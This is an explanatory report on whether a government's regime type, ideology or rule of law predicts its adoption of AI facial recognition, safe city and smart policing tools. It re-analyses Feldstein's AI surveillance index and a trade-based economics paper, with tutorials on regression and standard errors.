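# Does a government's politics predict its adoption of AI policing and surveillance tools?

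## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

AI surveillance is software that automatically identifies, tracks or flags people for the state, and governments of very different kinds buy it. In Xinjiang, China, the authorities combined biometric surveillance with social media monitoring to repress the whole region. Steven Feldstein calls this an extreme case in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*. Serbian officials hired the Chinese company Huawei to build a camera network that will reach every significant street in Belgrade. The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month trial of facial recognition cameras in Croydon, London, where more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

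China is a one-party state, Serbia holds elections on an uneven playing field, and Britain is one of the oldest parliamentary democracies, yet all three have bought AI policing or surveillance tools. This report asks whether politics still helps to predict such purchases. That is a narrower question than whether politics causes them, because a predictor only has to improve the guess. Learning that a country is an autocracy, or that a law-and-order party has just taken office, may or may not improve a guess that already accounts for the country's wealth, its level of crime and the companies that sell there.

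The outcome to predict is adoption, meaning the documented acquisition or deployment of a tool by a public authority. A record of adoption does not show how heavily or how lawfully officers use the tool. A single van on trial and a nationwide system both count as adoption.

### The tools

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into numbers and looks for a close match among stored faces. In live use, a camera scans everyone who walks past and the software compares each face with a watchlist. In Croydon, police fixed the cameras to street furniture such as lampposts, staff monitored them remotely, and officers nearby dealt with the people the software had matched. In retrospective use, police search a database after a crime, using a still from the scene. Britain uses both methods. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced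 a new retrospective algorithm for police forces and more vans for live use.

A safe city platform is a police command centre that combines cameras, licence plate readers, databases and analytics, and vendors usually sell it as one package. Lahore, in Pakistan, got 8,000 cameras as part of such a package in 2016. Feldstein groups these platforms with "smart cities", urban networks of thousands of sensors that help officials manage a city, so the category could include systems used as much for managing traffic as for policing.

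Smart policing covers data-driven tools that forecast crime, rank suspects or direct patrols. Marseille's mayor, for example, launched a project to combine predictive software with thousands of cameras from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. Social media monitoring uses algorithms to scan millions of online messages for people or topics of interest to the authorities. American police departments used it and facial recognition to identify suspects after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These categories overlap. A safe city contract can include facial recognition, so a researcher may count a single purchase in several categories.

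### Regime type, ideology and the rule of law

"Politics" can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. Regime type is how rulers gain power and who can check them. Governing ideology is what the party or leader in office believes about the state, order and liberty. The rule of law concerns whether laws bind officials as well as citizens, and whether courts and other institutions enforce them.

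The most common measure of regime type comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts countries into four categories.

| Category | What puts a country there | Countries in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law | 31 | France, Japan |
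| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with adequate suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | Argentina, United Kingdom, United States |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | India, Serbia, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |

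The boundaries between regime types are uncertain because expert scores carry measurement error. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is 87 democracies, but 21 countries lie so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Malaysia, Kenya and Nigeria sit just above the line, and Indonesia and Mexico just below it. Countries also change category. The United States was a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data for more than fifty years and became an electoral democracy in 2025, so the same American software purchase can be classified under either type, depending on which year's scores are used.

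Polity, an older scale that the Center for Systemic Peace maintains, gives each country a single number from −10 to +10. Its coders look at six things, which the University of Central Florida's *The Polity Project* groups under how executives come to power, what limits their authority, and how open political competition is. They consider only the institutions of central government, which is a limitation for this subject because a mayor or a provincial police chief often signs the contract for these tools. The project's threshold for a democracy is 6. Economists who studied international trade in surveillance AI set theirs at 7, calling the countries above it mature democracies and everyone else "autocracies and weak democracies". Polity's published data stop at 2018, after which the project lost its US government funding. The project now rates the United States at 0 and no longer counts it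 as a democracy, while V-Dem still does.

Freedom House, an American advocacy and research organisation, rates freedom rather than institutions. For *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), its analysts gave each of 195 countries up to four points on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. They weighted the two totals equally to label each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to its *FAQ*, Freedom House also calls a country an "electoral democracy" if it scores at least 7 points for its electoral process, 20 for political rights overall and 30 for civil liberties. This definition includes liberal democracies, which V-Dem puts in a separate category.

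Some researchers combine the scales. The 2019 edition of the AIGS Index, Feldstein's country list of documented AI surveillance, determined regime type by averaging scores from Freedom House, V-Dem's electoral index and the Economist Intelligence Unit (Carnegie Endowment, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*). It used V-Dem's four category names but assigned them using cut-offs of 2.5, 5 and 8 out of 10 on that average. A country can therefore be an electoral democracy in the index but have a different regime type in V-Dem's own table.

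Ideology is harder to measure across the world, because most data on parties come from rich democracies. *Identifying Ideologues* (Herre 2022) filled much of the gap by classifying the chief executives of 182 countries as leftist, centrist, rightist or non-ideological for each year from 1945, or from independence, to 2020. The coders read leaders' statements, their biographies and their parties' programmes, but did not infer leaders' beliefs from the policies they had carried out. If coders had marked leaders as authoritarian because they bought cameras, a later finding that authoritarian leaders buy cameras would be circular.

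In Herre's categories, leaders with the same ideology can run very different regimes. Nelson Mandela and Kim Il Sung both count as leftists, and Shinzo Abe and the Haitian dictator François Duvalier both count as rightists. But left and right here refer only to how far the state should intervene in markets. One free-market leader might distrust police databases as state intrusion, while another might want a small state with a very strong police force, and both would count as rightists.

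Party data offer more detail. V-Party, a companion to V-Dem, rates 1,955 parties in 169 countries between 1970 and 2019, using 665 experts according to the Quality of Government Institute. The experts rated parties only at elections, and generally only those with more than 5% of the vote, so a yearly measure of a government's ideology requires carrying the ratings forward and assuming that leader and party agree. The scale closest to the question comes from *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020), which asked specialists to place 277 parties between 0, strongly in favour of civil liberties, and 10, strongly in favour of tough measures to fight crime, and to rate their economic positions separately. It covers 32 countries, nearly all of them European, so it leaves out most of the governments whose purchases are in dispute.

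For the rule of law, the usual source is the World Justice Project, which surveys households and legal experts in 143 countries and jurisdictions and scores each on eight factors. Singapore shows why the rule of law needs to be measured separately from democracy. *Singapore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (Lum, 2026) reports that the country also came second for absence of corruption, yet V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. The measures overlap more than the concepts do, because V-Dem includes the rule of law in its liberal democracy score and Freedom House makes it one of seven topics. If liberal democracies turn out to buy or use these tools differently, their courts may explain more of the difference than their elections.

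### The rival explanations

The regime-type explanation is that autocracies should buy more, because rulers who face no fair election have more reason to watch their citizens and fewer judges and legislators who can block them. The ideological explanation is that a party that ranks order above liberty should buy sooner than one that distrusts the state, whatever the type of regime. Some researchers stress suppliers, arguing that purchases depend on what vendors and their home governments are willing to offer, finance and subsidise. Others stress security threats, since crime, terrorism and unrest give any government a motive to buy. Wealth and state capacity may matter more than any of these, because a country needs money, infrastructure and trained staff before it can run such a system.

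Several of these explanations can be true at once. A threatened autocracy that is offered a cheap loan fits three of them, so we cannot tell from one such case which explanation mattered.

### Reading the statistics

Single cases are weak evidence, so most of the evidence comes from comparing many countries. The simplest comparison is between the share of democracies and the share of autocracies that have the tools. It can be badly misleading, because freer countries tend to be richer and richer countries can afford more software. The Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2026) report the link between freedom and wealth both across countries and over time.

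Take an invented world of 50 democracies and 50 autocracies, in which most democracies are rich and most autocracies poor.

| | Democracies with the tools | Autocracies with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Poor countries | 3 of 10 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All countries | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Among both rich and poor countries, autocracies are 10 percentage points more likely than democracies to have the tools. Democracies lead by 20 points overall, as the bottom row shows, only because a larger share of them are rich.

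A control variable is a further characteristic that a researcher adds to the calculation in order to compare countries that are alike in that respect. Here it is wealth. The usual method, regression, fits an equation to the data, and for the invented world the equation is:

chance of adoption = 0.30 + 0.10 × autocracy + 0.50 × rich

The variables "autocracy" and "rich" equal 1 for countries that fit the label and 0 for the others. The 0.10 is the difference associated with autocracy among countries of equal wealth. Without the wealth variable, the same method gives −0.20, the misleading gap in the bottom row.

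Controls account only for what somebody has measured, and they can remove too much. If free institutions make a country richer, as the Atlantic Council argues, then democracy leads to adoption partly by increasing wealth, and holding wealth constant hides that part of the effect. Whether democracies buy more than autocracies and whether they buy more than equally rich autocracies are both fair questions, and they can have opposite answers.

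A standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary if chance had produced a different set of cases. As a rule of thumb, researchers treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero when it is at least about twice its standard error. In the invented world, the 10-point gap at equal wealth has a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point lead for democracies to a 30-point lead for autocracies. The real world has fewer than 200 countries, so researchers cannot keep adding cases. Following the same countries for many years adds rows of data but much less information, because a country that has the tools this year will almost certainly have them next year. Careful researchers therefore group, or "cluster", the rows by country when they calculate standard errors.

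An interaction term lets the effect of one thing depend on another. If a year of protests raises the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points in democracies and 15 in autocracies, the interaction between protest and autocracy is the extra 10 points. Claims that autocrats buy these tools to keep control usually rest on an estimate of this kind. If autocracies bought more than democracies by the same margin in years with and without protests, some other motive would explain the gap just as well.

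A country fixed effect is a separate baseline for each country. It lets the researcher compare each country with itself over time and ask whether it became more likely to buy AI policing or surveillance tools after something about it changed. This controls for every stable trait, measured or not, such as terrain, colonial history or a long habit of heavy policing. But a country whose regime type never changes during the study adds nothing to the estimate for regime type, and most countries keep the same regime type over five or ten years. Leaders change far more often. Many countries in Herre's data have had both leftist and rightist heads of government in recent decades, so the method suits questions about ideology better than questions about democracy.

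## The case that regime type is a poor predictor

The best-known argument against the regime-type explanation comes from Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), he listed the countries whose governments had AI surveillance tools and found many democracies and many autocracies among them. He concluded that regime type is "a poor predictor" of adoption and that military spending is a better one.

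A list of adopters that includes both democracies and autocracies is weak evidence that regime type is a poor predictor. Smokers and non-smokers both develop lung cancer, yet smoking strongly predicts it. The argument depends on the share of democracies and the share of autocracies that have the tools, and those shares depend on what Feldstein counted.

### Compiling the index

The 2019 edition of the AIGS Index covers 176 countries. Feldstein started with V-Dem's country list, which leaves out microstates with fewer than 250,000 people, and made two changes. One full-time researcher, with some volunteer help, then searched country by country for public evidence in English and other languages, including news articles, company documents, academic work, reports by campaign groups and submissions from experts. Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019, and a few go back to 2012.

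Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. The first was major newspapers and magazines such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, and the second was large national media. The third was blog posts and other thinly sourced web pages, which he used only when several other sources agreed. He left out countries for which the evidence remained circumstantial, including Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan. He also left out automated passport gates at airports and technologies, such as cloud computing, that surveillance systems rely on but that have many other uses. Three categories remained: smart or safe city platforms, facial recognition and smart policing.

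The coding is yes or no, so a country with one documented system gets the same "yes" as a country with thousands. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a showcase system, with better cameras and a command centre whose software detects unusual movements and crowds. A gift like that would be enough to put France on the list beside China. In Xinjiang, Chinese police run a platform that combines camera footage with checkpoint scans and health, banking and legal records, and they detain and question the people it flags.

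Feldstein chose the simple coding deliberately. Governments hide much of what they do in this field, and he thought any attempt to score how heavily each one used its tools would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. For similar reasons, he did not separate lawful surveillance from abusive surveillance. As a result, the index can capture only one of the ways politics might matter. If autocracies and democracies were equally likely to buy at least one system, the index would show no difference between them, even if autocracies used these tools ten times as much.

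### The 2019 results

Feldstein found the tools in 75 of the 176 countries, or 43%. Facial recognition was the most common, in 64 countries, followed by smart or safe city platforms in 56 and smart policing in 52. He published the adoption rates by regime type only as percentages, but his appendix labels each of the 75 adopters by regime type. Only one set of country totals for the regime types fits both the percentages and the labels, and it adds up to 176.

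| Regime type in the 2019 index | Countries with the tools | All countries of that type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 20 | 39 | 51% |
| Electoral democracy | 25 | 61 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracy | 20 | 49 | 41% |
| Closed autocracy | 10 | 27 | 37% |
| All | 75 | 176 | 43% |

The shares fall, though not very steeply, towards the bottom of the table, whereas they should rise if autocracies were much more likely to adopt these tools. The gap between liberal democracies and closed autocracies is 14 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so it is not statistically significant by the usual rule of thumb. The combined rates are 45% for the two kinds of democracy and 39% for the two kinds of autocracy.

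Someone who knew only that 43% of countries had the tools would do best to guess "no" for every country, and would be right about 101 of them. Learning each country's regime type would justify only one change, which is to guess "yes" for liberal democracies, since just over half of them had the tools. That would raise the number of correct guesses to 102. On the narrow question of whether regime type alone helps to predict a documented purchase, the 2019 data support Feldstein about as strongly as they could.

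Feldstein's adoption rates are much weaker evidence on whether autocracies buy more than equally rich democracies, because he did not adjust them for wealth. This could matter in places like sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer than a quarter of countries had the tools. Feldstein attributed this mainly to weak infrastructure, since the region has eighteen of the twenty countries with the lowest internet use. Poor autocracies might want the tools more than rich democracies do but lack the money to buy them, though his table cannot show whether this is so. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used trade records instead of a list of adopters in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, and found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI.

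In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan (2022) combined Feldstein's Carnegie data with datasets from Stanford University and the World Bank. They used multinomial logit, a regression for outcomes with several unordered categories, to test what determines whether a country imports AI products from the United States or from China. Both countries sold to democracies and autocracies. Regime type did not explain China's exports, but it did help to explain American exports, which went to a smaller and richer set of buyers. This is only a partial test of Feldstein's claim, because the outcome covers AI products in general and concerns the choice of supplier as well as the decision to buy. It does suggest that regime type can help predict one country's sales but not another's, a difference that would not show up in a single list of adopters.

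### The 2022 update

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found surveillance tools in 97 of 179 countries, or 54%. Facial recognition in public places had reached 78 countries, smart policing 69, and smart or safe city platforms 64. He added a fourth category, social media surveillance, and documented it in 38 countries. He again left out airport gates, and he did not count surveillance by private companies. The new edition covers "big data" systems as well as AI, so the wider definition may account for some of the growth from 75 countries to 97. The new category cannot explain the growth in facial recognition from 64 countries to 78, though better reporting might explain part of it.

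V-Dem classified 52 of the 97 adopters as democracies. Feldstein described this as slightly more democracies than autocracies having the tools. Comparing adoption rates also requires the number of democracies and autocracies in the world. *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues, 2022) counted 34 liberal democracies, 60 electoral autocracies and 30 closed autocracies in 2021. V-Dem rated 179 countries that year, so the other 55 were electoral democracies, making 89 democracies and 90 autocracies in total.

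| Group in 2022 | Countries with the tools | All countries in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 52 | 89 | 58% |
| Autocracies | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| Swing states | 44 | 67 | 66% |
| All other countries | 53 | 112 | 47% |
| All | 97 | 179 | 54% |

The share of democracies with these tools is about 8 percentage points higher than the share of autocracies, with a standard error of about 7. Adding eight more autocracies to the list would erase that lead, and an index compiled from public sources could easily miss governments that keep their purchases secret. Guessing "yes" for every country would be right 97 times. Knowing which countries are democracies would not add a single correct guess, because exactly half of the autocracies have the tools, so guessing "yes" or "no" for them does equally well.

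Comparing the two editions is risky because Feldstein changed how he classified regimes between them. The number of autocracies with the tools appears to rise by half, from 30 to 45, while the number of democracies rises only from 45 to 52. But in 2019 he averaged three democracy scores, and in 2022 he used V-Dem's own categories. India, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia and Singapore all count as electoral democracies in the first edition and as electoral autocracies in the second. Armenia moved the other way. Some of these countries had really changed, but the new method alone could also change a country's category. So a good part of the apparent increase among autocracies consists of countries that already had the tools.

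Both editions are now several years old. Feldstein last updated the data in March 2022 and published the most recent edition, Version 4, that June. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, still cited the 2019 count of 56 countries that use AI to keep cities "safe". The total number of democracies has changed little, since Nord and colleagues count only two fewer for 2025 than V-Dem did for 2021. But a recount of adopters could easily widen or narrow the 8-point gap, so the 2022 edition cannot show whether democracies are still slightly ahead.

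### Whether adoption peaks in the middle

Comparing democracies with autocracies can hide an effect of regime type. Suppose countries in the middle of the scale from autocracy to democracy buy the most AI policing and surveillance tools, while secure democracies and closed dictatorships buy fewer. These middle countries would raise the average on both sides of the dividing line, so the two averages could be nearly equal even though regime type mattered a good deal.

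In the 2022 edition, Feldstein identified 67 swing states, countries that combine democratic and autocratic traits, and found the tools in 44 of them (66%), against 47% of all other countries. The 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, and it is the only difference between political groups in either edition that looks distinguishable from chance. V-Dem classes 38 of the swing states as democracies and 29 as electoral autocracies. Feldstein thought that authoritarian uses of technology might appeal more to governments whose courts, legislatures and media are too weak to check them. He also gave reasons that have little to do with regime type. Of the 67 countries, 55 belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas lending and construction. India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya face terrorism, insurgency or large inflows of refugees. Sheena Greitens, a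 political scientist, has likewise argued that domestic demand matters as well as Chinese supply.

However, the way he selected the swing states weakens the comparison. He started with every country that scored between Serbia's 0.342 and Jamaica's 0.81 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index. He then removed small island states and countries with fewer than two million people, although he kept Montenegro, which has about 600,000. He also removed countries with clear authoritarian traits or recent turmoil, namely Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Mali, Myanmar and Somaliland. All the countries he removed are in the table's "all other countries" group. Small, poor or war-torn places are among the least likely to buy a police command centre, so including them lowers the rate to which the swing states are compared.

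The size of this effect depends on how many countries he removed and how many of them had the tools. If he removed twenty, two of which had the tools, a fairer comparison group would contain 92 countries, 51 of them (55%) with the tools. The lead of the swing states would fall from 18 points to about 10, with a standard error of about 8, and would no longer be clearly different from chance.

The 2019 appendix allows a second check because it lists every adopter by name. It includes 29 of the 67 countries that Feldstein later called swing states (43%) and 46 of the roughly 109 others (42%). The swing states therefore had almost no lead in 2019, even though the same selection rule already worked in their favour. Between the two editions, the list gained fifteen swing states and seven other countries. If swing states do adopt more, the difference emerged within about three years.

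That is possible, since governments with weaker finances may have waited until prices fell or a vendor offered a loan. Feldstein's focus on swing states in his 2022 paper could also explain the timing, since researchers tend to find more evidence about the countries they study. The new social media category could also have added more countries from the middle than from the extremes. A peak in the middle is therefore worth testing, but the two editions do not establish it. Even if the 2022 figures are accurate, they improve prediction only modestly. Guessing "yes" for swing states and "no" for all other countries gives 103 correct answers out of 179, six more than guessing "yes" for every country.

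### Military spending as the better predictor

Feldstein ranked countries by their total military spending in 2018 and found AI surveillance in 40 of the top 50 (80%), compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). Guessing "yes" for the 50 biggest spenders and "no" for the rest gives 131 correct answers out of 176, compared with 102 for guesses based only on regime type. Adoption falls further down the ranking. All of the 18 biggest spenders have the tools, as do 21 of the countries ranked 51st to 100th, but only six adopters are ranked below 100th, among them Mongolia, Rwanda and Mauritius. Feldstein classifies 29 of the 40 big-spending adopters as democracies and 11 as autocracies. The 40 include rich countries such as Germany and Japan as well as Pakistan.

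So he was right that military spending predicts better. It is less clear what it is a predictor of, because he used total spending, which is a product of three things:

total military spending = population × income per person × share of income spent on the military

Only the share of income spent on the armed forces describes how militarised a country is. A country of 100 million people with an average income of $10,000 that spends 1% of its income on its armed forces has a total of $10 billion. A country of 5 million people with the same average income that spends 6% is six times as militarised, but its total is only $3 billion. A ranking by total spending therefore puts large and rich countries near the top, whatever their attitude to security.

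A large population also makes a "yes" in the index more likely, even if police are no keener on the technology. A large country has many cities and police forces, and the index needs evidence from only one of them. Suppose every police force in the world had a 2% chance of acquiring a system that a journalist or vendor then made public. A country with ten forces would have an 18% chance of a "yes", and a country with a hundred would have an 87% chance.

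Feldstein partly recognised this. He explained the finding by saying that countries with large military budgets tend to have more economic and technological capacity and to face particular threats. The first explanation is mostly about wealth and the second is about security, and his data cannot separate them. He suggested that future researchers compare AI surveillance with internal security budgets, which would be closer to the motive he had in mind than military spending. It would also help to measure military spending as a share of national income, and to compare countries of similar population and average income.

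Unver and Ertan found that military spending and average income, measured by GDP per person, were both among the strongest determinants of American AI exports. This is some evidence that military spending is not merely a stand-in for average income where the seller is American, although it may still be one for a country's size. They found no robust pattern for Chinese exports, which fits poorly with Feldstein's account. He traced Chinese technology to 63 of his 75 adopters in 2019, so if military spending mattered in the way he proposed, it should help to predict purchases from Chinese suppliers.

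The effect of wealth may also depend on who is selling. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (Ünver and Ertan, 2024), a later study of trade between 2010 and 2020, found that Chinese exports of AI and other advanced technology clustered in countries with lower GDP per person, and American exports in richer ones. In a list that pools all suppliers, these tendencies would partly cancel out, making average income look less important than it is for either seller. Country size could still raise the chance of buying from either. It is therefore the most likely explanation for the link between total military spending and adoption, though none of these studies isolates its effect.

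The appendix also gives no military spending rank for eight of the 75 adopters. Those eight include six of the ten closed autocracies on the list, among them Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela. If any of these six spend heavily on their militaries, they count against military spending as a predictor only because their figures are missing. Military spending may therefore predict adoption somewhat better than 131 correct guesses suggest, but the index provides little evidence that it works among the most closed regimes.

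### Governance and abuse

Feldstein's claim that regime type is a poor predictor concerns which governments acquire AI surveillance tools. He thought politics did matter to which governments abuse them. He wrote that the most important factor in abuse is the quality of a country's governance, which he would judge by whether the government has a pattern of human rights violations, whether the rule of law is strong, and whether independent institutions can hold officials to account. He expected autocratic and semi-autocratic governments to abuse AI surveillance more often than liberal democracies, and he named China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as governments that exploit it for mass surveillance.

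Feldstein did not treat democracy as a guarantee against surveillance abuse. Police in Baltimore secretly recorded the entire city from the air, taking a photograph every second, and used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters. On the Mexican border, the Israeli company Elbit Systems built dozens of towers in Arizona that can spot a person more than seven miles away, and Feldstein questioned how far American law covered such systems. Writing about swing states, he reported from his earlier research that abuse of surveillance technology tends to follow when governments curtail political liberties, and he expected less of it where strong laws protect privacy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise treats authoritarianism as a matter of practices, however the regime is formally classified.

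The AIGS Index cannot test this part of Feldstein's argument, because he did not record how governments used what they bought. His support for it comes from particular cases and his other research. If he is right, regime type could still help predict which governments will use facial recognition cameras against the opposition, even though it hardly helps predict which ones own them, because V-Dem's criteria for a liberal democracy include independent courts and the rule of law. Feldstein supposed that European democracies buy these systems mainly to control migration and track terrorists, while Egypt and Kazakhstan want to contain dissent. The index records the same "yes" for all of these governments, and their equipment is much the same.

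## The case that autocracies and weak democracies seek these tools more

Feldstein's index records which governments have the tools and which companies supply them, but it does not count their purchases. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used his sources to build a dataset of individual international deals. In the April 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, that they favour Chinese suppliers, and that they buy more from China in years of political unrest. The paper is still a working paper, and Kao (2025) lists it as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*.

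The economists argue that governments that restrict speech and assembly already rely on repression, so software that can pick out protesters is more useful to them than to governments that have to tolerate protest. Chinese companies may have the most suitable software because they developed much of it for a state that wanted to suppress unrest at home. The economists wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that the question matters especially for developing countries, many of which have fragile institutions and growing ties to China through trade, aid, loans and investment.

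The economists count every country that scores below 7 on Polity as an autocracy or weak democracy, which groups the harshest dictatorships with countries one point short of mature democracy. The results therefore cannot show whether closed autocracies or weak democracies buy more, or whether adoption peaks in the middle of the scale.

### From 1,300 citations to 1,636 deals

The economists started with the 1,300 citations behind Feldstein's 2019 index, which cover 75 importing countries. They wrote a program to download the text of each source and used a Stanford University language-processing package to identify the seller's country, the buyer's country, the year, the company and whether the deal involved smart city technology. At least one research assistant then checked each source. Only 313 of the 1,300 described an actual trade deal.

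They next searched the website of every company in Feldstein's sources, as well as news coverage of those companies, and processed the resulting 15,351 sources in the same way. To check how many deals the software was missing, they read all 206 of the Google sources it had rejected and found only two mistakes. The total was now 1,377 deals.

Feldstein had set out to draw attention to surveillance states, which could have skewed his choice of companies. The economists therefore took a list of 2,878 facial recognition companies from Capital IQ, a financial database, and searched for deals by those they had not yet covered. The final record has 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. The Capital IQ search added only 259 deals. The other 84% came from companies already in Feldstein's sources, so the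 record is not independent of his index, though it is much more detailed.

The record counts sales to businesses as well as governments, so a deal does not always mean that a government adopted the technology. The economists included business sales on the grounds that many are government subcontracts. The German company Bosch's security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao counts as a deal, as does Huawei's safe city system in Laos. If private buyers are more common in mature democracies, the record exaggerates how much those countries' governments bought. Smart city deals are a better measure of government adoption because the buyers are explicitly governments, and the economists repeated most of their calculations on those deals alone.

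The record also leaves out domestic sales, such as those from Chinese companies to Chinese police or from American companies to American police departments. Imports therefore understate adoption in countries with strong AI industries, which include China, the world's largest autocracy, and several rich democracies. The economists found that autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy from China, so a lack of domestic suppliers may explain part of their apparent preference for imports.

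It is also unclear how much of the record concerns facial recognition. In the January 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues counted 201 facial recognition deals for China and 128 for the United States in one passage, but 250 and 215 AI deals in another. According to the news report *China Is the World's Biggest Face Recognition Dealer*, the larger figures cover deals involving "some form of AI". If so, 80% of the Chinese deals but only 60% of the American ones involved facial recognition. The 2025 version calls all 1,636 deals "surveillance AI".

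### The raw averages

Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, of which 48 are mature democracies. At least 92 of the 100 have a recorded import of this technology, so regime type can predict little about whether a large economy has bought any from abroad. The number of deals and the choice of seller vary much more.

| Average number of deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
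|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other sellers | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Smart city deals, all sellers | 14.7 | 6.4 |

Mature democracies made, on average, more than twice as many deals as the other countries. The gap of 9.7 deals has a standard error of about 5, because a few very active importers pull up the average for mature democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies bought slightly more from China, but the gap of 0.6 deals is barely larger than its standard error. The clearest difference is in purchases from the United States, where mature democracies averaged three times as many deals.

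The averages need some caution because they imply a total of about 1,320 deals, whereas the paper reports 1,488 for these 100 countries. The averages in the January 2023 version, 20.9 and 9.4, match the reported total, and their ratio is nearly the same.

These figures do not show whether autocracies seek the tools more, because the typical mature democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large and trades more of everything. The economists needed to test whether a country imports more surveillance AI than its general pattern of trade would suggest.

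### Why the comparison includes steam turbines

Some pairs of countries trade a lot for reasons that are hard to measure, such as long-standing business ties or a convenient shipping route. A country that imports little surveillance AI may import little advanced technology of any kind. The economists therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in "other frontier technologies", a set of advanced non-AI goods. Whatever makes two countries trade more in general should affect both kinds of trade, so subtracting one from the other should remove that effect.

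To choose the goods, they took a list of ten technologies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, including robotics, drones and genomics, and picked the 16 customs codes that seemed closest to it, because customs statistics have no code for AI. The codes are broad and fit the list loosely; one covers steam turbines and another covers radioactive materials.

Customs offices routinely record ordinary shipments, whereas an AI deal enters the record only if somebody publicised it. The number of AI deals can't be compared with the value of shipped goods, so for both, the economists recorded only whether a trade link exists. A link exists if a selling country and a buying country have at least one recorded deal in a given technology. Germany would have one link with Chile whether it sold Chile one system or fifty.

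### The importer regression

The main regression has 402,300 rows, one for every combination of seller, buyer and type of good. Its simplest version gives the following equation:

chance of a trade link = baseline − 0.038 × autocracy − 0.375 × AI + 0.033 × autocracy × AI + controls

Here "autocracy" equals 1 if the buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and "AI" equals 1 for surveillance AI. The controls are the sizes of the two economies and the distance between them.

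For the other frontier technologies, the AI terms are zero, and autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to have a trade link with a given seller. The −0.375 reflects how much rarer AI links are than links in goods like turbines. The economists' claim rests on the interaction term, which adds 3.3 points when the buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy and the product is surveillance AI. Its standard error is 0.7, so the estimate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

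The gap between the two groups of countries in surveillance AI combines both the 3.3 points and the 3.8-point shortfall that applies to every kind of good. The table below shows the calculation, using an invented baseline of 40% to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Chance of a trade link | Other frontier technologies | Surveillance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 40.0% | 40.0 − 37.5 = 2.5% |
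| Autocracy or weak democracy | 40.0 − 3.8 = 36.2% | 40.0 − 3.8 − 37.5 + 3.3 = 2.0% |
| Gap | −3.8 points | −0.5 points |

The gap in surveillance AI is half a percentage point in favour of mature democracies. Changing the baseline would change every percentage in the table but neither gap. The economists ran three more versions with extra controls, such as shared borders, languages and legal systems, and another four on smart city deals alone. The net gap is about zero in all eight versions, ranging from −0.6 to +0.1 points, though they give no standard error for it.

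"More likely to import surveillance AI" therefore refers to proportions within each country's trade. Autocracies and weak democracies lag behind mature democracies in advanced imports generally, but not in surveillance AI, which fits the idea that they give these tools a higher priority than other technology. The trade data do not show that an autocracy is more likely to buy surveillance AI than a democracy with an economy of the same size. On that question they agree with Feldstein's index, in which the two groups had similar adoption rates.

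Even the narrower claim depends on measuring gaps in percentage points. China and the United States together made 449 surveillance AI deals with 140 partners, or about three deals per partner. If other sellers are similar, the 1,488 deals amount to fewer than 500 links among more than 22,000 possible pairs of seller and buyer, or about 2%. A gap of 3.8 points is hardly possible at that average, because mature democracies would need to have links about ten times as often as other countries. The gap in surveillance AI was almost bound to be smaller than the gap in goods that a large share of countries trade, so the interaction was likely to be positive whatever governments wanted.

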